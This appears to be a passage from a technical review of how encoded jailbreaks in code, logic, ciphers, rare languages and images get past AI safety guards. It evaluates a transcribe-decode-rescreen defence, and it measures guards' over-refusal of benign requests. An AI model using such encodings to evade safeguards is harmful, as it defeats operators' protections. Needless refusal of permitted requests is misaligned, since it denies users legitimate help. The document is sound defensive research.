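Best-of-suite attack success assumes an attacker who tries every format on every behaviour and can recognise the harmful answer. Many attackers are less thorough, and the measure overstates the danger from them. Against WildGuard alone, best-of-suite success is 77%, but an attacker who picks one of the eleven formats at random succeeds 19% of the time, and one who always uses the format that works best overall succeeds 45% of the time.

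Attackers may also find it hard to recognise success, because someone who lacks the knowledge to do without technical instructions may not be able to tell a correct answer from a useless one. Sending eleven versions of the same question from one account also gives the operator a chance to notice, which a score based on separate requests can't reflect. Still, software can generate and send the formats automatically, so an operator worried about serious misuse shouldn't assume that attackers will try only one format.

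Some of the union also comes from repeated attempts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), a separate group, ran the same automated attack more than once against an unguarded open model with 7 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on 74% of behaviours, but the results of two runs correlated at only 0.62, where 1 would mean that both runs succeeded on the same behaviours. At those rates, two runs together would succeed on about 81%.

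A suite of eleven attacks gives the attacker eleven attempts at each request, so part of its advantage over a single attack may come from trying again rather than from using different formats. A tester can check this by running the strongest attack eleven times and counting a request as successful if any run succeeds. Zhang and colleagues set their target models to pick the most likely next word each time, which should limit the benefit of repeated attempts, although their results still varied between runs.

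Adding attacks to a suite can raise the union score but never lower it, so scores from suites of different sizes aren't comparable. WildGuard with decoding has a union score of 68% on all eleven attacks and 45% on nine of them. A vendor could therefore report a lower, better score for the same product by testing it against fewer attacks.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed suite understates what an attacker can do by learning from failures. Zhang and colleagues tested this on WildGuard with decoding. One attack succeeded on 7% of behaviours when it sent a single prepared request for each. When the attacker could revise the request over eight rounds based on how the system reacted, the attack succeeded on 31% in one run and 38% in another. Letting the attacker also choose image formats gave 34%, between the two earlier results.

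These scores are lower than the 68% that the fixed suite scored against the same configuration. The adaptive attack started from one idea, while the suite covered eleven formats. An adaptive test therefore doesn't replace a broad one, and a tester who runs both can take the union of their results.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a guard's score can depend heavily on which adaptive attack the tester uses. A guard with 8 billion parameters cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard. A tester who ran only the first attack would have missed that the second was about six times as likely to succeed.

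A table of guards could report both kinds of test, as RobustBench does for image classifiers. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench as a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models. For each model, the leaderboard lists the accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced (the "best known" figure). The AutoAttack column lets readers compare models on equal terms, and the other column shows how much further a stronger attack has already lowered each model's accuracy.

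### Calibrating the judge

The choice of judge matters a lot for encoded attacks, because the target often answers without giving the attacker anything useful. In the stronger of the two adaptive runs, the system answered 94 of 100 requests, but the judge labelled only 38 of the answers harmful. Counting every answer as a success would have more than doubled the score.

To calibrate a judge, a tester has people label a sample of responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then measures their agreement with the judge. Zhang and colleagues used 100 stored responses, including 30 chosen because candidate judges had disagreed about them. The judge matched the human labels on 84. Humans called 62 responses harmful and the judge called 50 harmful, so two raters labelling at random with those frequencies would agree on 50 on average. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum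 possible agreement above chance: (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68.

The two kinds of error behind that 0.68 affect the union differently. The judge missed 23% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. False alarms accumulate because the union gives each behaviour eleven chances to trigger one. If the judge's mistakes were independent, a system that answered every prompt harmlessly would have a measured best-of-suite attack success of 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%, when the true figure is zero.

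The real effect would be smaller, because a judge is unlikely to mistake a guard's fixed message for a harmful answer, and the harmful answers the judge misses lower the score. The 5% is also uncertain, since it comes from only 38 harmless responses. It still makes sense to have a person read the cases where only one attack broke a behaviour, because a single wrong label there changes the union.

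When Zhang and colleagues relabelled the same responses with a second judge, a more lenient OpenAI model, the union rose by 0 to 14 points across 15 configurations, but the three configurations they compared for each guard stayed in the same order. Comparisons between configurations under one judge are therefore more reliable than the union values themselves.

Two obvious choices of judge had problems. HarmBench's own classifier agreed somewhat less well with the human labels, at 0.61, and 15 of the 100 responses were too long for it to read. Answers to code and formal-logic attacks tend to be long, so it would skip many of the cases that matter most here. WildGuard takes little compute to run, but it flagged responses that mentioned a harmful aim without achieving it, which inflated the measured success of code and other encoded attacks by tens of points.

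When a target repeats an encoded request instead of answering it, a judge may mistake the repeated request for a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues added a rule to HarmBench's instructions to exclude these repetitions and answers to a different question. The rule probably makes the labels more accurate, but it means their attack success rates aren't strictly comparable with published HarmBench results.

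Calibration on one kind of response may not hold for another. Agreement was only 0.49 for answers to formal-logic attacks, although that figure is based on 25 responses. The sample also came from an earlier round of the project and did not include the final image formats.

An easy way to check a judge is to run it on answers to benign requests. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues did this with a yes-or-no jailbreak judge and plain-text requests. The judge classified 61% to 70% of the answers as successful jailbreaks, although no attack had taken place, so the paper reports refusal rates and omits attack success.

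### Intervals and paired tests

With 100 behaviours, the random choice of behaviours alone makes a score uncertain by 8 to 10 points in either direction. In *Blind, Not Weak*, a union of 43% has a 95% interval of about 34% to 53%, and a union of 49% has an interval of about 39% to 59%. Ranking two guards on that six-point difference would mean little. Halving the width of these intervals takes about four times as many behaviours.

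These intervals don't cover the variation between repeated runs of the same test. Zhang and colleagues ran their full set of guards three times, and individual unions differed between runs by up to 8 points on one target and 10 on the other, though typically by 3 to 3.5. Over-refusal varied less. The union is sensitive because a changed result for any one of the eleven attacks can change the result for the whole behaviour. They kept the three runs separate because merging them would have given the attacker three tries at each attack.

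A comparison is more precise when both configurations face the same behaviours, because the tester can then use McNemar's test, which counts only the behaviours whose result changed. Re-screening runs the guard on the transcribed but undecoded text as well as the decoded text. With WildGuard and Qwen, it lowered the union from 68% to 43%, stopping the attacks on 28 behaviours but letting them succeed on 3 others. If re-screening made no difference, each of those 31 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 5 in a million.

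The evidence for decoding was much weaker. Adding it to WildGuard lowered the union from 77% to 68%, with 13 behaviours improving and 4 getting worse. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance with probability 0.049, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05.

That cut-off is too lenient for a study with many comparisons. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Zhang and colleagues made 20 comparisons, 10 for decoding and 10 for re-screening, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests and lowers it to 0.0025. The re-screening result for WildGuard easily meets the new cut-off, but the decoding result does not.

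A result that fails the corrected test may still be real. In most of the decoding comparisons, between 17 and 27 of the 100 behaviours changed. If decoding truly helped two behaviours for each one it harmed, the uncorrected test would detect this only 21% to 37% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 72 changed behaviours, or a test set of roughly 270 to 420 at the same rate of change. A test set of 100 behaviours can reveal large effects but will often miss one of this size.

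Ignoring the pairing can also produce the wrong answer. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues gave four models the same 100 encoded harmful requests and tested whether their refusal rates differed by more than chance. Their first test treated the requests as different for each model and gave a p-value of 0.12. Accounting for the shared requests lowered it to 0.03.

### Leaving out one attack at a time

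A union can also depend too much on one attack. In a leave-one-attack-out analysis, the tester removes each attack in turn and recalculates the results from the rest.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out each attack in turn for their ten pairs of guard and target. With all eleven attacks included, decoding produced a significant improvement, after correction, in none of the ten pairs, and re-screening did so in eight. Without the code-based attack, decoding produced a significant improvement in nine pairs and re-screening in two. Removing any other attack changed either of the eleven-attack counts by at most two.

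Decoding weakened nine of the eleven attacks but strengthened the code-based one, whose average success over the ten pairs rose from 36% with the guard alone to 52% with decoding. The code-based attack could now break many of the behaviours that decoding protected from other attacks, so they still counted as broken in the union. Re-screening brought the code-based attack's average success back down to 32%.

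The study also reports how many behaviours only the code-based attack could break. Subtracting that number from the union gives the score without that attack. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent.

| Guard | All eleven attacks: guard alone | All eleven attacks: with decoding | Without the code attack: guard alone | Without the code attack: with decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
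| WildGuard | 77 | 68 | 58 | 45 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 78 | 66 | 60 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 | 68 | 58 | 41 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 | 81 | 73 | 55 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 | 71 | 65 | 44 |

The effect of decoding changes from an increase of 2 points to a reduction of 18 for ThinkGuard, and from an increase of 12 points to a reduction of 6 for Llama Guard 3. The change for WildGuard is smaller, from a reduction of 9 points to one of 13. The jump from 0 to 9 significant results makes the shift look more uniform than it is, because the count depends only on whether each result crossed the cut-off.

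Which version of the suite to use depends on the system. Attackers can write code, so scores that leave out the code-based attack are too optimistic for most systems. But the claim that decoding does little for a guard applies only when that attack is available. An operator who already handles code by a separate rule would learn more from the two right-hand columns. On image attacks alone, decoding gave a significant improvement in 8 of the 10 pairs.

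### Leaked plaintext and faulty attacks

A test of encoded attacks has to store the original harmful request alongside the encoded one, so that the judge can decide whether the answer matches the original. The defence must receive only the encoded version, because that is all a real attacker sends, and seeing the plain request would make its task much easier.

Zhang and colleagues found this error in their own tests. Two of the published defences they used for comparison, SemanticSmooth and ECSO, check the user's request as part of their decision, and the test software had been giving them the unencoded request. Correcting this changed the defences' unions by −4 to +7 points and barely affected over-refusal. In three of the four comparisons, the defence looked weaker after the correction.

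The error did little harm here because both defences left most behaviours open to attack anyway, but it could be far larger elsewhere. Most guards in the study blocked code-form requests much less often than plain ones, so a guard that received the plain version by mistake could appear to block both equally well. A tester can check for a leak by replacing the stored plaintext with an unrelated harmless sentence and leaving the encoded request unchanged. If a defence that normally gives consistent verdicts then changes them, it has been using the plaintext.

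WildGuard, which reads only text, blocked 52% of the requests in one of the six image formats because that attack leaves a key phrase in the text field. It blocked none in the other five. An average over the six formats would wrongly suggest that WildGuard has a slight ability to screen images.

Faulty attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The researchers used a language model to translate the 100 harmful requests into classical Chinese, but it refused to translate 26 of them. The test then sent the text of those refusals to the guard as if they were attacks, which could not succeed. Removing the classical Chinese attack lowers the unions by 0 to 6 points, so the effect of the missing translations is probably small. Opening a sample of the encoded files before the test would have exposed the problem.

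Zhang and colleagues also compared their software with the published descriptions of every attack and defence, and found that four attacks and both comparison defences differed. After they fixed the software and reran the tests, 35 of the 36 affected comparisons did not differ significantly from before, but decoding no longer had any result that passed the Bonferroni correction. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* lists twelve faults in their measurements, six of which had made the models look safer than they were.

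## Transcribing, decoding and screening again

One remedy for encoded jailbreaks is to turn each request into plain words before the guard screens it. In *Blind, Not Weak*, a July 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues built a pipeline that does this and put it in front of five guards. They measured how each step changed the guards' decisions on harmful and benign requests.

### The pipeline

The target model does the conversion itself, so the pipeline needs no training and works with any guard that accepts text.

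1. If the request includes an image, the target model transcribes all the text in it and adds one sentence about anything else the image shows.
2. The software joins this transcription to the request's text field.
3. The target model restates the joined text as a plain request of one or two sentences. Its instructions forbid it to answer.
4. The guard screens the restatement. If the guard flags it, the user gets a fixed refusal.
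5. If the operator has turned on re-screening, the guard also screens the joined text, and a flag there blocks the request too.
6. If the guard has flagged nothing, the target model answers the original request, image included.

Suppose a user photographs a note that reads "How do I get rid of a wasp nest?" and types "Please answer this." The transcription repeats the question and mentions a handwritten note. The restatement might be "The user wants to know how to remove a wasp nest." The guard screens that sentence. With re-screening, it also screens the typed words together with the transcription. The target model then answers the photo and the typed words as it would without the pipeline.

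The guard and the target therefore work from different versions of the request. If the restatement leaves out the harmful part, the guard passes a harmless sentence and the target may answer the harmful original. The target could answer the restatement instead, which would avoid this, but many users would get an answer to a question they hadn't asked. Zhang and colleagues had a judge compare 2,200 restatements of encoded requests with the plain originals. Qwen2.5-VL-7B preserved the specific request 41.6% of the time and InternVL3-8B 51.4%. Both did much better on images (60.8% and 83.2%) than on text encodings (18.6% and 13.2%).

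A restatement can still help a guard when it loses the details. Qwen preserved the request in only 44% of the set-theory attacks, but WildGuard blocked 92% of them after decoding, probably because Qwen kept the topic more often than the exact request.

### Earlier defences that transform the request

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) introduced ECSO, which has no separate guard. It is based on the observation that vision-language models often answer harmful requests when an image is attached, but can still recognise afterward that the answer was unsafe. The target answers, then checks its own answer. If it judges the answer unsafe, it turns the image into text and answers again from that text, so that the underlying language model's refusal training can take effect. On the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B, the paper reports safety improvements of 37.6% and 71.3% on two multimodal benchmarks.

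*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduces SemanticSmooth, which makes several reworded copies of a request, has the target answer each one, and chooses by vote which answer to return. The full method also learns which kind of rewording to apply. The paper reports that, in tests with three language models and three attacks, SemanticSmooth balanced robustness and normal performance better than the competing defences.

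*DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a system closer to the pipeline above. Detectors look for obfuscated requests, and a reverse layer turns them back into ordinary language for Llama Guard to screen. The system also adds about 4 million trainable parameters to Llama Guard's 8 billion to help it handle template-based jailbreaks. An operator could put a similar reverse layer in front of a black-box guard, but adding parameters requires access to the guard's weights.

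| Defence | What it rewrites | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe and decode | Every request, into a plain restatement | A separate guard, before the target answers |
| ECSO | The image, only after a suspicious answer | The target's check of its own answer |
| SemanticSmooth | The text field, several times | A vote over the target's answers |
| DecipherGuard | Text that the detectors flag as obfuscated | An adapted Llama Guard |

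DecipherGuard is built on the assumption that Llama Guard works better on natural language than on obfuscated text. That holds for most guards and encodings, but Zhang and colleagues found an exception. With Qwen as the target, Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of requests from the code-based attack in their original form but only 21% after the model had restated them. A program that reverses a cipher exactly would not lose content this way, so the risk is more in letting a language model summarise the request.

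Zhang and colleagues also tested ECSO and SemanticSmooth against their eleven attacks. With Qwen, best-of-suite attack success was 86% for ECSO and 81% for SemanticSmooth, compared with 89% for no defence. ECSO does nothing to text-only requests, and its captions leave an encoding in place. SemanticSmooth passes images on unchanged. Its advantage came almost entirely from the code-based attack, whose success rate dropped from 59% to 2% because a summary of the program no longer delivers the hidden request.

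Neither defence much changed how often Qwen refused benign requests. On an earlier set of such requests, it refused 27% with ECSO, 24% with SemanticSmooth and 26% with no guard. However, the researchers reimplemented both methods and limited SemanticSmooth to summarising, so these results are weaker evidence about the original versions.

### Five steps measured on the guard

Decoding gives the guard both new content and new wording, so comparing a guard's results with and without decoding doesn't show which change helped. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by testing five versions of the input in one experiment with WildGuard, Qwen and the six image formats. In one version, Qwen reworded the transcription without decoding it. The researchers counted how often the guard's fixed refusal message appeared, without using a judge.

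| What WildGuard screens | Attacks blocked | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The text field only | 9% | 0% |
| The transcription | 92% | 69% |
| The transcription, reworded but not decoded | 42% | 46% |
| The decoded restatement | 69% | 48% |
| The restatement and the transcription | 95% | at least 69% |

Some of these figures are sums of the reported changes. The last benign figure is a minimum because re-screening blocks everything the guard would block based on the transcription alone.

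The transcription was the best single input for catching attacks. Rewriting it loses words the guard needs. The transcription kept 79.6% of the content words in the original harmful request, compared with 39.6% for the decoded restatement and 25.0% for the rewording.

But the transcription was also the most expensive single input for benign users. The difference between the two block rates is 23 points for the transcription and 21 for the restatement, so decoding made WildGuard more lenient without making it noticeably better at separating attacks from benign requests. (The benign requests came from OR-Bench-Hard and did not match the harmful ones by theme.)

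The researchers repeated the experiment with the other four guards. The table shows the change in block rate at each step, in percentage points.

| Step | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 3 | ThinkGuard | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription added: attacks | +84 | +80 | +70 | +69 | +17 |
| Transcription added: benign | +69 | +70 | +9 | +26 | +28 |
| Transcription reworded: attacks | −51 | −45 | −47 | −43 | −42 |
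| Decoded instead of reworded: attacks | +27 | +26 | +27 | +27 | +25 |
| Re-screening added: attacks | +26 | +21 | +25 | +23 | +21 |

GuardReasoner-VL is the only one of the five guards that receives images, and transcription helped it least. This supports the explanation that the other four gained so much because they had previously received none of the text in the images.

Transcription raised the guards' block rates on benign requests by 9 to 70 points. Llama Guard 3 and ThinkGuard gained almost the same number of blocked attacks, but the block rate on benign requests rose by 26 points for ThinkGuard and only 9 for Llama Guard 3. Operators considering transcription should measure this increase on their own guard. It will usually be smaller on ordinary traffic than on OR-Bench-Hard.

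The researchers repeated the five steps on InternVL3 with two guards. The transcription again added 70 points for Llama Guard 3, and it added 16 points for GuardReasoner-VL, about the same as before. They couldn't separate the effects of rewording and decoding there, because InternVL3 mostly copied the transcription when asked to reword it.

The gain may not come entirely from giving the guard content it lacked, because transcription also changes the length and format of what the guard screens. With InternVL3, transcribing and decoding together raised GuardReasoner-VL's attack blocking by 15 points, even though that guard already received the images.

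### What decoding adds and loses

Decoding is most useful for text encodings, where the guard receives the full text but often fails to recognise the request. For WildGuard with Qwen, decoding raised the block rate from 54% to 92% on set theory, from 29% to 83% on formal logic, and from 20% to 46% on classical Chinese. It made almost no difference on the code-based attack, where the block rate went from 28% to 27%.

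For images, decoding let more attacks through than transcription alone. Across five image formats, attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time when WildGuard screened the transcription and 12.0% when it screened the restatement. The format that scatters the request across a grid accounted for a little under half of the increase, more than any other format, because one short restatement rarely reassembled the pieces. But decoding also reduced refusals of benign images from 76% to 57%, probably because the restatement softens wording that looks alarming.

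These effects largely cancelled out in WildGuard's best-of-suite score. Removing the decoding step changed it from 68% to 66% with Qwen and from 70% to 67% with InternVL3, and neither change was significant.

Results differed for the other guards. Without decoding, Llama Guard 3's score with Qwen improved from 78% to 58% (lower is better), since it could again screen the code it was good at blocking. ThinkGuard improved from 81% to 68% and Qwen3Guard from 68% to 64%, while GuardReasoner-VL got worse, from 71% to 82%. The tests without decoding came from a separate run, and scores can drift by up to 10 points between runs, so only Llama Guard 3's change is clearly larger than that drift.

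### How the benign requests reached the guard

The final over-refusal figures use the balanced set of 300 OR-Bench-Hard requests. The researchers sent each one twice, once as plain text and once as an image with the request removed from the text field, as in most of the image attacks.

A table in the preprint's supplement contradicts these results. It shows transcribing and decoding lowering over-refusal for most guards, and the accompanying text concludes that only re-screening increases it. The figures almost certainly come from the earlier batch, in which the researchers accidentally left each request in the text field. The table gives WildGuard alone an over-refusal rate of 77.5% with Qwen, averaged over text and images. In the final data, WildGuard's rate is 79% on text and 17% on images, which averages 48%. An average of 77.5% would require about 76% on images, which a text-only guard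 could reach only if the text field contained the request. The main results use the corrected images, so they are the ones to rely on.

Weighting text and images equally also affects how much over-refusal appears to increase. For WildGuard with Qwen, transcribing and decoding raised over-refusal on images from 17% to 57% but lowered it on text from 79% to 68%. With equal weights, the overall rate rises by 14 points. If only 10% of requests were images, it would fall from about 73% to 67%. The overall rate would stay the same at about 22% images, so transcribing and decoding could reduce over-refusal for an operator with mostly text traffic.

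All the benign text requests were in ordinary words, and the benign images were plain pictures of text. None used code, set theory or a rare language, so the figures don't measure what users of those formats would experience.

### Results for five guards

The tables show best-of-suite attack success over eleven attacks and 100 harmful behaviours, then over-refusal, both as percentages. "Decoding" means the full conversion, with the guard screening only the restatement. "Re-screening" adds the check on the undecoded text.

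With no guard, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has an attack success rate of 89% and refuses 25.8% of benign requests.

| Guard with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Attack success: guard alone | Attack success: decoding | Attack success: re-screening | Over-refusal: guard alone | Over-refusal: decoding | Over-refusal: re-screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77 | 68 | 43 | 48.2 | 62.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 | 68 | 50 | 49.3 | 62.0 | 83.2 |
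| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 | 71 | 63 | 65.2 | 59.2 | 84.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 78 | 49 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 | 81 | 58 | 44.3 | 47.2 | 61.8 |

With no guard, InternVL3-8B has an attack success rate of 94% and refuses 59.8% of benign requests.

| Guard with InternVL3-8B | Attack success: guard alone | Attack success: decoding | Attack success: re-screening | Over-refusal: guard alone | Over-refusal: decoding | Over-refusal: re-screening |
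|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86 | 70 | 49 | 74.8 | 81.5 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83 | 76 | 55 | 75.8 | 84.0 | 91.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 88 | 76 | 69 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 90.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82 | 81 | 61 | 59.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| ThinkGuard | 83 | 81 | 62 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 81.8 |

In all ten pairs, the complete pipeline with re-screening had lower attack success than the guard alone, by 17 to 37 points, but higher over-refusal, by about 4 to 35 points. With the best configuration, an attacker who tried all eleven formats still succeeded on 43 of 100 behaviours.

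InternVL3's own refusals keep over-refusal from falling below 50%, so an operator who wanted a lower rate would have to change the target model. Llama Guard 3 with re-screening added only 4 points to InternVL3's over-refusal rate without a guard and 9.7 to Qwen's, while WildGuard with re-screening added 29.3 points for InternVL3 and 57.5 for Qwen.

### Configurations that no other beats

A configuration is hard to justify if another has both lower attack success and lower over-refusal. Counting the unguarded model, there are sixteen configurations for each target. Only four with Qwen survive this comparison:

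- No guard: 89% attack success and 25.8% over-refusal
- Llama Guard 3 alone: 66% and 29.0%
- Llama Guard 3 with re-screening: 49% and 35.5%
- WildGuard with re-screening: 43% and 83.3%

With InternVL3, the four are Llama Guard 3 in all three configurations and WildGuard with re-screening. Using no guard is not among them only because over-refusal was half a point lower with Llama Guard 3 alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

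For Qwen, these figures fairly clearly favour Llama Guard 3 over WildGuard when the two are used for re-screening. WildGuard has 6 points less attack success but 48 points more over-refusal. With 100 behaviours, a 6-point difference is within the margin of error, and the ranking changed when Zhang and colleagues reran the tests. Attack success with WildGuard was 43%, 46% and 51% in the three runs, while with Llama Guard 3 it was 49% every time. In the third run, Llama Guard 3 was better on both measures.

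With InternVL3, WildGuard was ahead in all three runs, by 12, 4 and 3 points. An operator would still have to accept about 25 points of over-refusal to get that lead.

Llama Guard 3's advantage has a serious gap, because the over-refusal figures here include no harmless requests in code form, and it blocked 61% of those, as described earlier. Re-screening also depends on the guard's reaction to code, since it catches the code-based attack in code form. A company whose users paste a lot of code should test this configuration on harmless code before choosing it.

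### The empty region

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that none of their 30 guarded configurations had both attack success of 40% or less and over-refusal below 70%. They take this as evidence of a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

The lowest attack success rate in the grid was 43%, so the region would be empty even if the over-refusal limit were 100%. Its emptiness alone therefore shows only that these defences are too weak to reach 40%, not that safety and usefulness conflict. The result also depends on the limits, which the researchers set after seeing the data in order to describe the gap. With limits of 50% on both measures, Llama Guard 3 with re-screening would fall inside the region on Qwen.

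Adding a check to the same guard gives better evidence of a trade-off. Re-screening lowered attack success and raised over-refusal in all ten pairs, but by very different amounts. On Qwen, attack success fell by 25 points and over-refusal rose by 21 with WildGuard, while with Llama Guard 3 attack success fell by 29 points and over-refusal rose by 2.3. Part of Llama Guard 3's improvement only undid the harm from decoding, so it is fairer to compare the result with the guard alone. On that comparison, attack success fell by 17 points and over-refusal rose by 6.5. The trade-off is real for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, but switching guards can reduce the added over-refusal far more than any pipeline adjustment the researchers tried.

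### Changing the threshold

A guard's default threshold might be a bad one, so Zhang and colleagues varied each guard's threshold over its whole range, using the probabilities that the guard assigns to "safe" and "unsafe". Each threshold gives the guard a different operating point, or pair of error rates.

They calculated attack success at a given threshold without rerunning the target model. They counted a behaviour as broken if the guard let through an attack that the unguarded target had already answered harmfully. At the default thresholds, the result was within 2 points of the attack success they had measured directly.

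The table shows the lowest attack success rate, in percent, that each guard could reach on Qwen under three limits on over-refusal. A value of 89 means the guard could stay under the limit only by blocking nothing.

| Guard | Default threshold | Over-refusal up to 35% | Up to 50% | Up to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 68 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| ThinkGuard | 77 | 89 | 65 | 56 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 | 89 | 68 | 57 |
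| WildGuard | 76 | 89 | 74 | 70 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 85 | 89 | 88 | 88 |

Llama Guard 3 was the only guard with a clearly poor default. A stricter threshold reduced its attack success by 11 points and raised over-refusal by about 2, from 29% to 31%. That is more than half the benefit it got from the full pipeline with re-screening, with no extra model calls. (The two results come from separate runs, and the threshold figures appear to use the earlier, less varied benign sample.)

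With three guards, the share of behaviours broken fell no lower than 56% or 57%. The six image formats alone break 55% when Qwen has no guard, so at those minimums the text-only guards were probably catching almost everything they could. Changing the threshold can't help them catch the image attacks, because they never receive the text in the images.

The researchers varied the threshold only for guards used alone. A higher threshold on the re-screening check might keep much of its benefit while blocking fewer benign requests, but they didn't test this. Adjusting the threshold also requires a probability or score from the guard, and a black-box service may return only a verdict.

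### Rewording the instructions and enlarging the decoder

The pipeline also depends on the wording of its two instructions to the target model. Zhang and colleagues compared their original wording with two paraphrases, using WildGuard, Qwen and decoding without re-screening. These tests cover nine of the eleven attacks, so the scores are lower than those in the main table. All figures are percentages.

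| Wording | Attacks blocked | Benign requests blocked | Best-of-suite attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.6 | 55.0 | 45 | 63.5 |
| Paraphrase A | 75.6 | 78.0 | 28 | 78.5 |
| Paraphrase B | 61.2 | 68.0 | 39 | 75.5 |

Paraphrase A lowered attack success by 17 points, a statistically clear change and a large one for an edit meant to preserve the meaning. But it also raised the share of benign requests that WildGuard blocked by 23 points, and the share of attacks by 13. With paraphrase B, WildGuard blocked slightly fewer attacks than with the original and far more benign requests. With either paraphrase, WildGuard blocked a larger share of benign requests than of attacks.

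Almost all of Paraphrase A's improvement was on images. For comparison, re-screening with the original wording reduced attack success on the same nine formats to 12%, with 84% over-refusal. Operators who write their own instructions should therefore expect their results to differ from the published ones, especially for images, and should test benign requests whenever they edit the wording.

The researchers also replaced the 7-billion-parameter decoder with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Qwen still transcribed the images and answered the requests. Before the test, they checked whether the larger model would restate harmful requests without refusing, and it restated all 40 they tried.

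With the larger decoder and re-screening, attack success on the same nine attacks rose from 12% to 19% against WildGuard and fell from 32% to 25% against GuardReasoner-VL, but neither change was significant. On images, attack success against GuardReasoner-VL fell from 25% to 5%, nearly all because the larger decoder better restated requests scattered across a grid. On text encodings, it rose from 14% to 25% against GuardReasoner-VL and from 9% to 16% against WildGuard. Over-refusal rose by 3 to 4 points. The test left out the code-based attack, the main remaining problem after decoding, so it doesn't show whether a larger decoder would improve the full score.

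### New behaviours and untested systems

The main pattern held on the second set of 100 harmful behaviours. Re-screening lowered attack success in all ten pairs on both sets, by an average of 19.1 points on the original set and 18.0 on the new one. Decoding lowered it by an average of 5.3 points on the original set and 10.0 on the new one. Decoding again made Llama Guard 3 worse on Qwen, by 4 points compared with 12 on the original set.

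The replication used the same benchmark, attacks and target models, so it can't show how the pipeline would perform elsewhere. The researchers also didn't repeat the threshold, wording or decoder tests on the new behaviours.

They list several other limits. The study covers two open target models, five open guards and one benign benchmark. The guards screened only requests, so a guard on the target's answers might have caught some of the remaining attacks. The pipeline can't help when an attack leaves no readable request to recover, such as when tiny changes to an image's pixels influence the model directly. The published tests of ECSO and SemanticSmooth used different transformations and attacks, so they don't independently confirm these results.

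A more capable target model would probably transcribe images better, but that may not improve the trade-off between blocking attacks and blocking benign images. InternVL3 preserved requests from images better than Qwen did. With decoding, WildGuard blocked 89.8% of image attacks on InternVL3 and 69.7% on Qwen. But decoding also raised the share of benign images blocked by 67.3 percentage points on InternVL3, compared with 50.3 on Qwen. Because the text was clearer, the guard recognised more harmful requests but also misjudged more harmless ones.

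### Cost

An image request that passes the guard needs three calls to the target model, to transcribe, restate and answer it. A text request needs two because there is nothing to transcribe. Re-screening adds a second call to the guard but none to the target.

In matched tests, Zhang and colleagues found that transcribing and decoding took 2.21 times as many target calls as the guard alone and 1.89 times as long. Re-screening raised these figures to 2.23 times as many calls and 2.20 times as long. ECSO needed about the same number of calls but took 3.25 times as long, mainly because of its long captions. SemanticSmooth, as the researchers ran it, made five target calls per request plus ten calls to smaller models.

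These ratios come from attack requests, many of which the guard blocked before the target had to answer. Most ordinary requests pass, so the average number of target calls would be closer to the full two or three. The increase in total time could still be smaller for requests with long answers, because a restatement is only a sentence or two. But the user has to wait for the transcription, the restatement and the guard's verdict before the answer begins.

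## Combining several safeguards

The best single pipeline in *Blind, Not Weak* still left 43 of 100 harmful behaviours open to an attacker with eleven formats. Security advice often recommends putting another safeguard behind the first. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this advice assumes different safeguards fail on different requests. They found no earlier study that had measured whether this is true for any pair of safeguards.

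### When two layers miss the same request

A second safeguard adds protection only if it stops harmful requests that the first one misses. It does so less often when both tend to miss the same requests.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful requests that each layer misses on its own. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that the misses are independent and 1 means that both layers miss exactly the same requests. If both layers screen the same requests and either can block, the share that both miss is

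p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each of two layers misses 30% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The square root in the formula is 0.21, so a correlation of 0.5 raises the joint miss rate to 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. This is still better than the 30% that one layer misses, but the second layer now stops only 35% of the attacks that get past the first, compared with 70% of all attacks when tested alone.

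False refusals also accumulate across layers, because a benign request gets an answer only if every layer passes it. In the table, each layer is also assumed to wrongly block 10% of benign requests.

| Correlation | Harmful requests both layers miss | Benign requests at least one layer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% |

When two guards tend to make the same mistakes, combining them adds less protection but also wrongly blocks fewer additional benign requests. The correlation between their missed harmful requests can differ from the correlation between their wrongly blocked benign ones. The ideal partner for a guard would miss different harmful requests but wrongly block the same benign ones.

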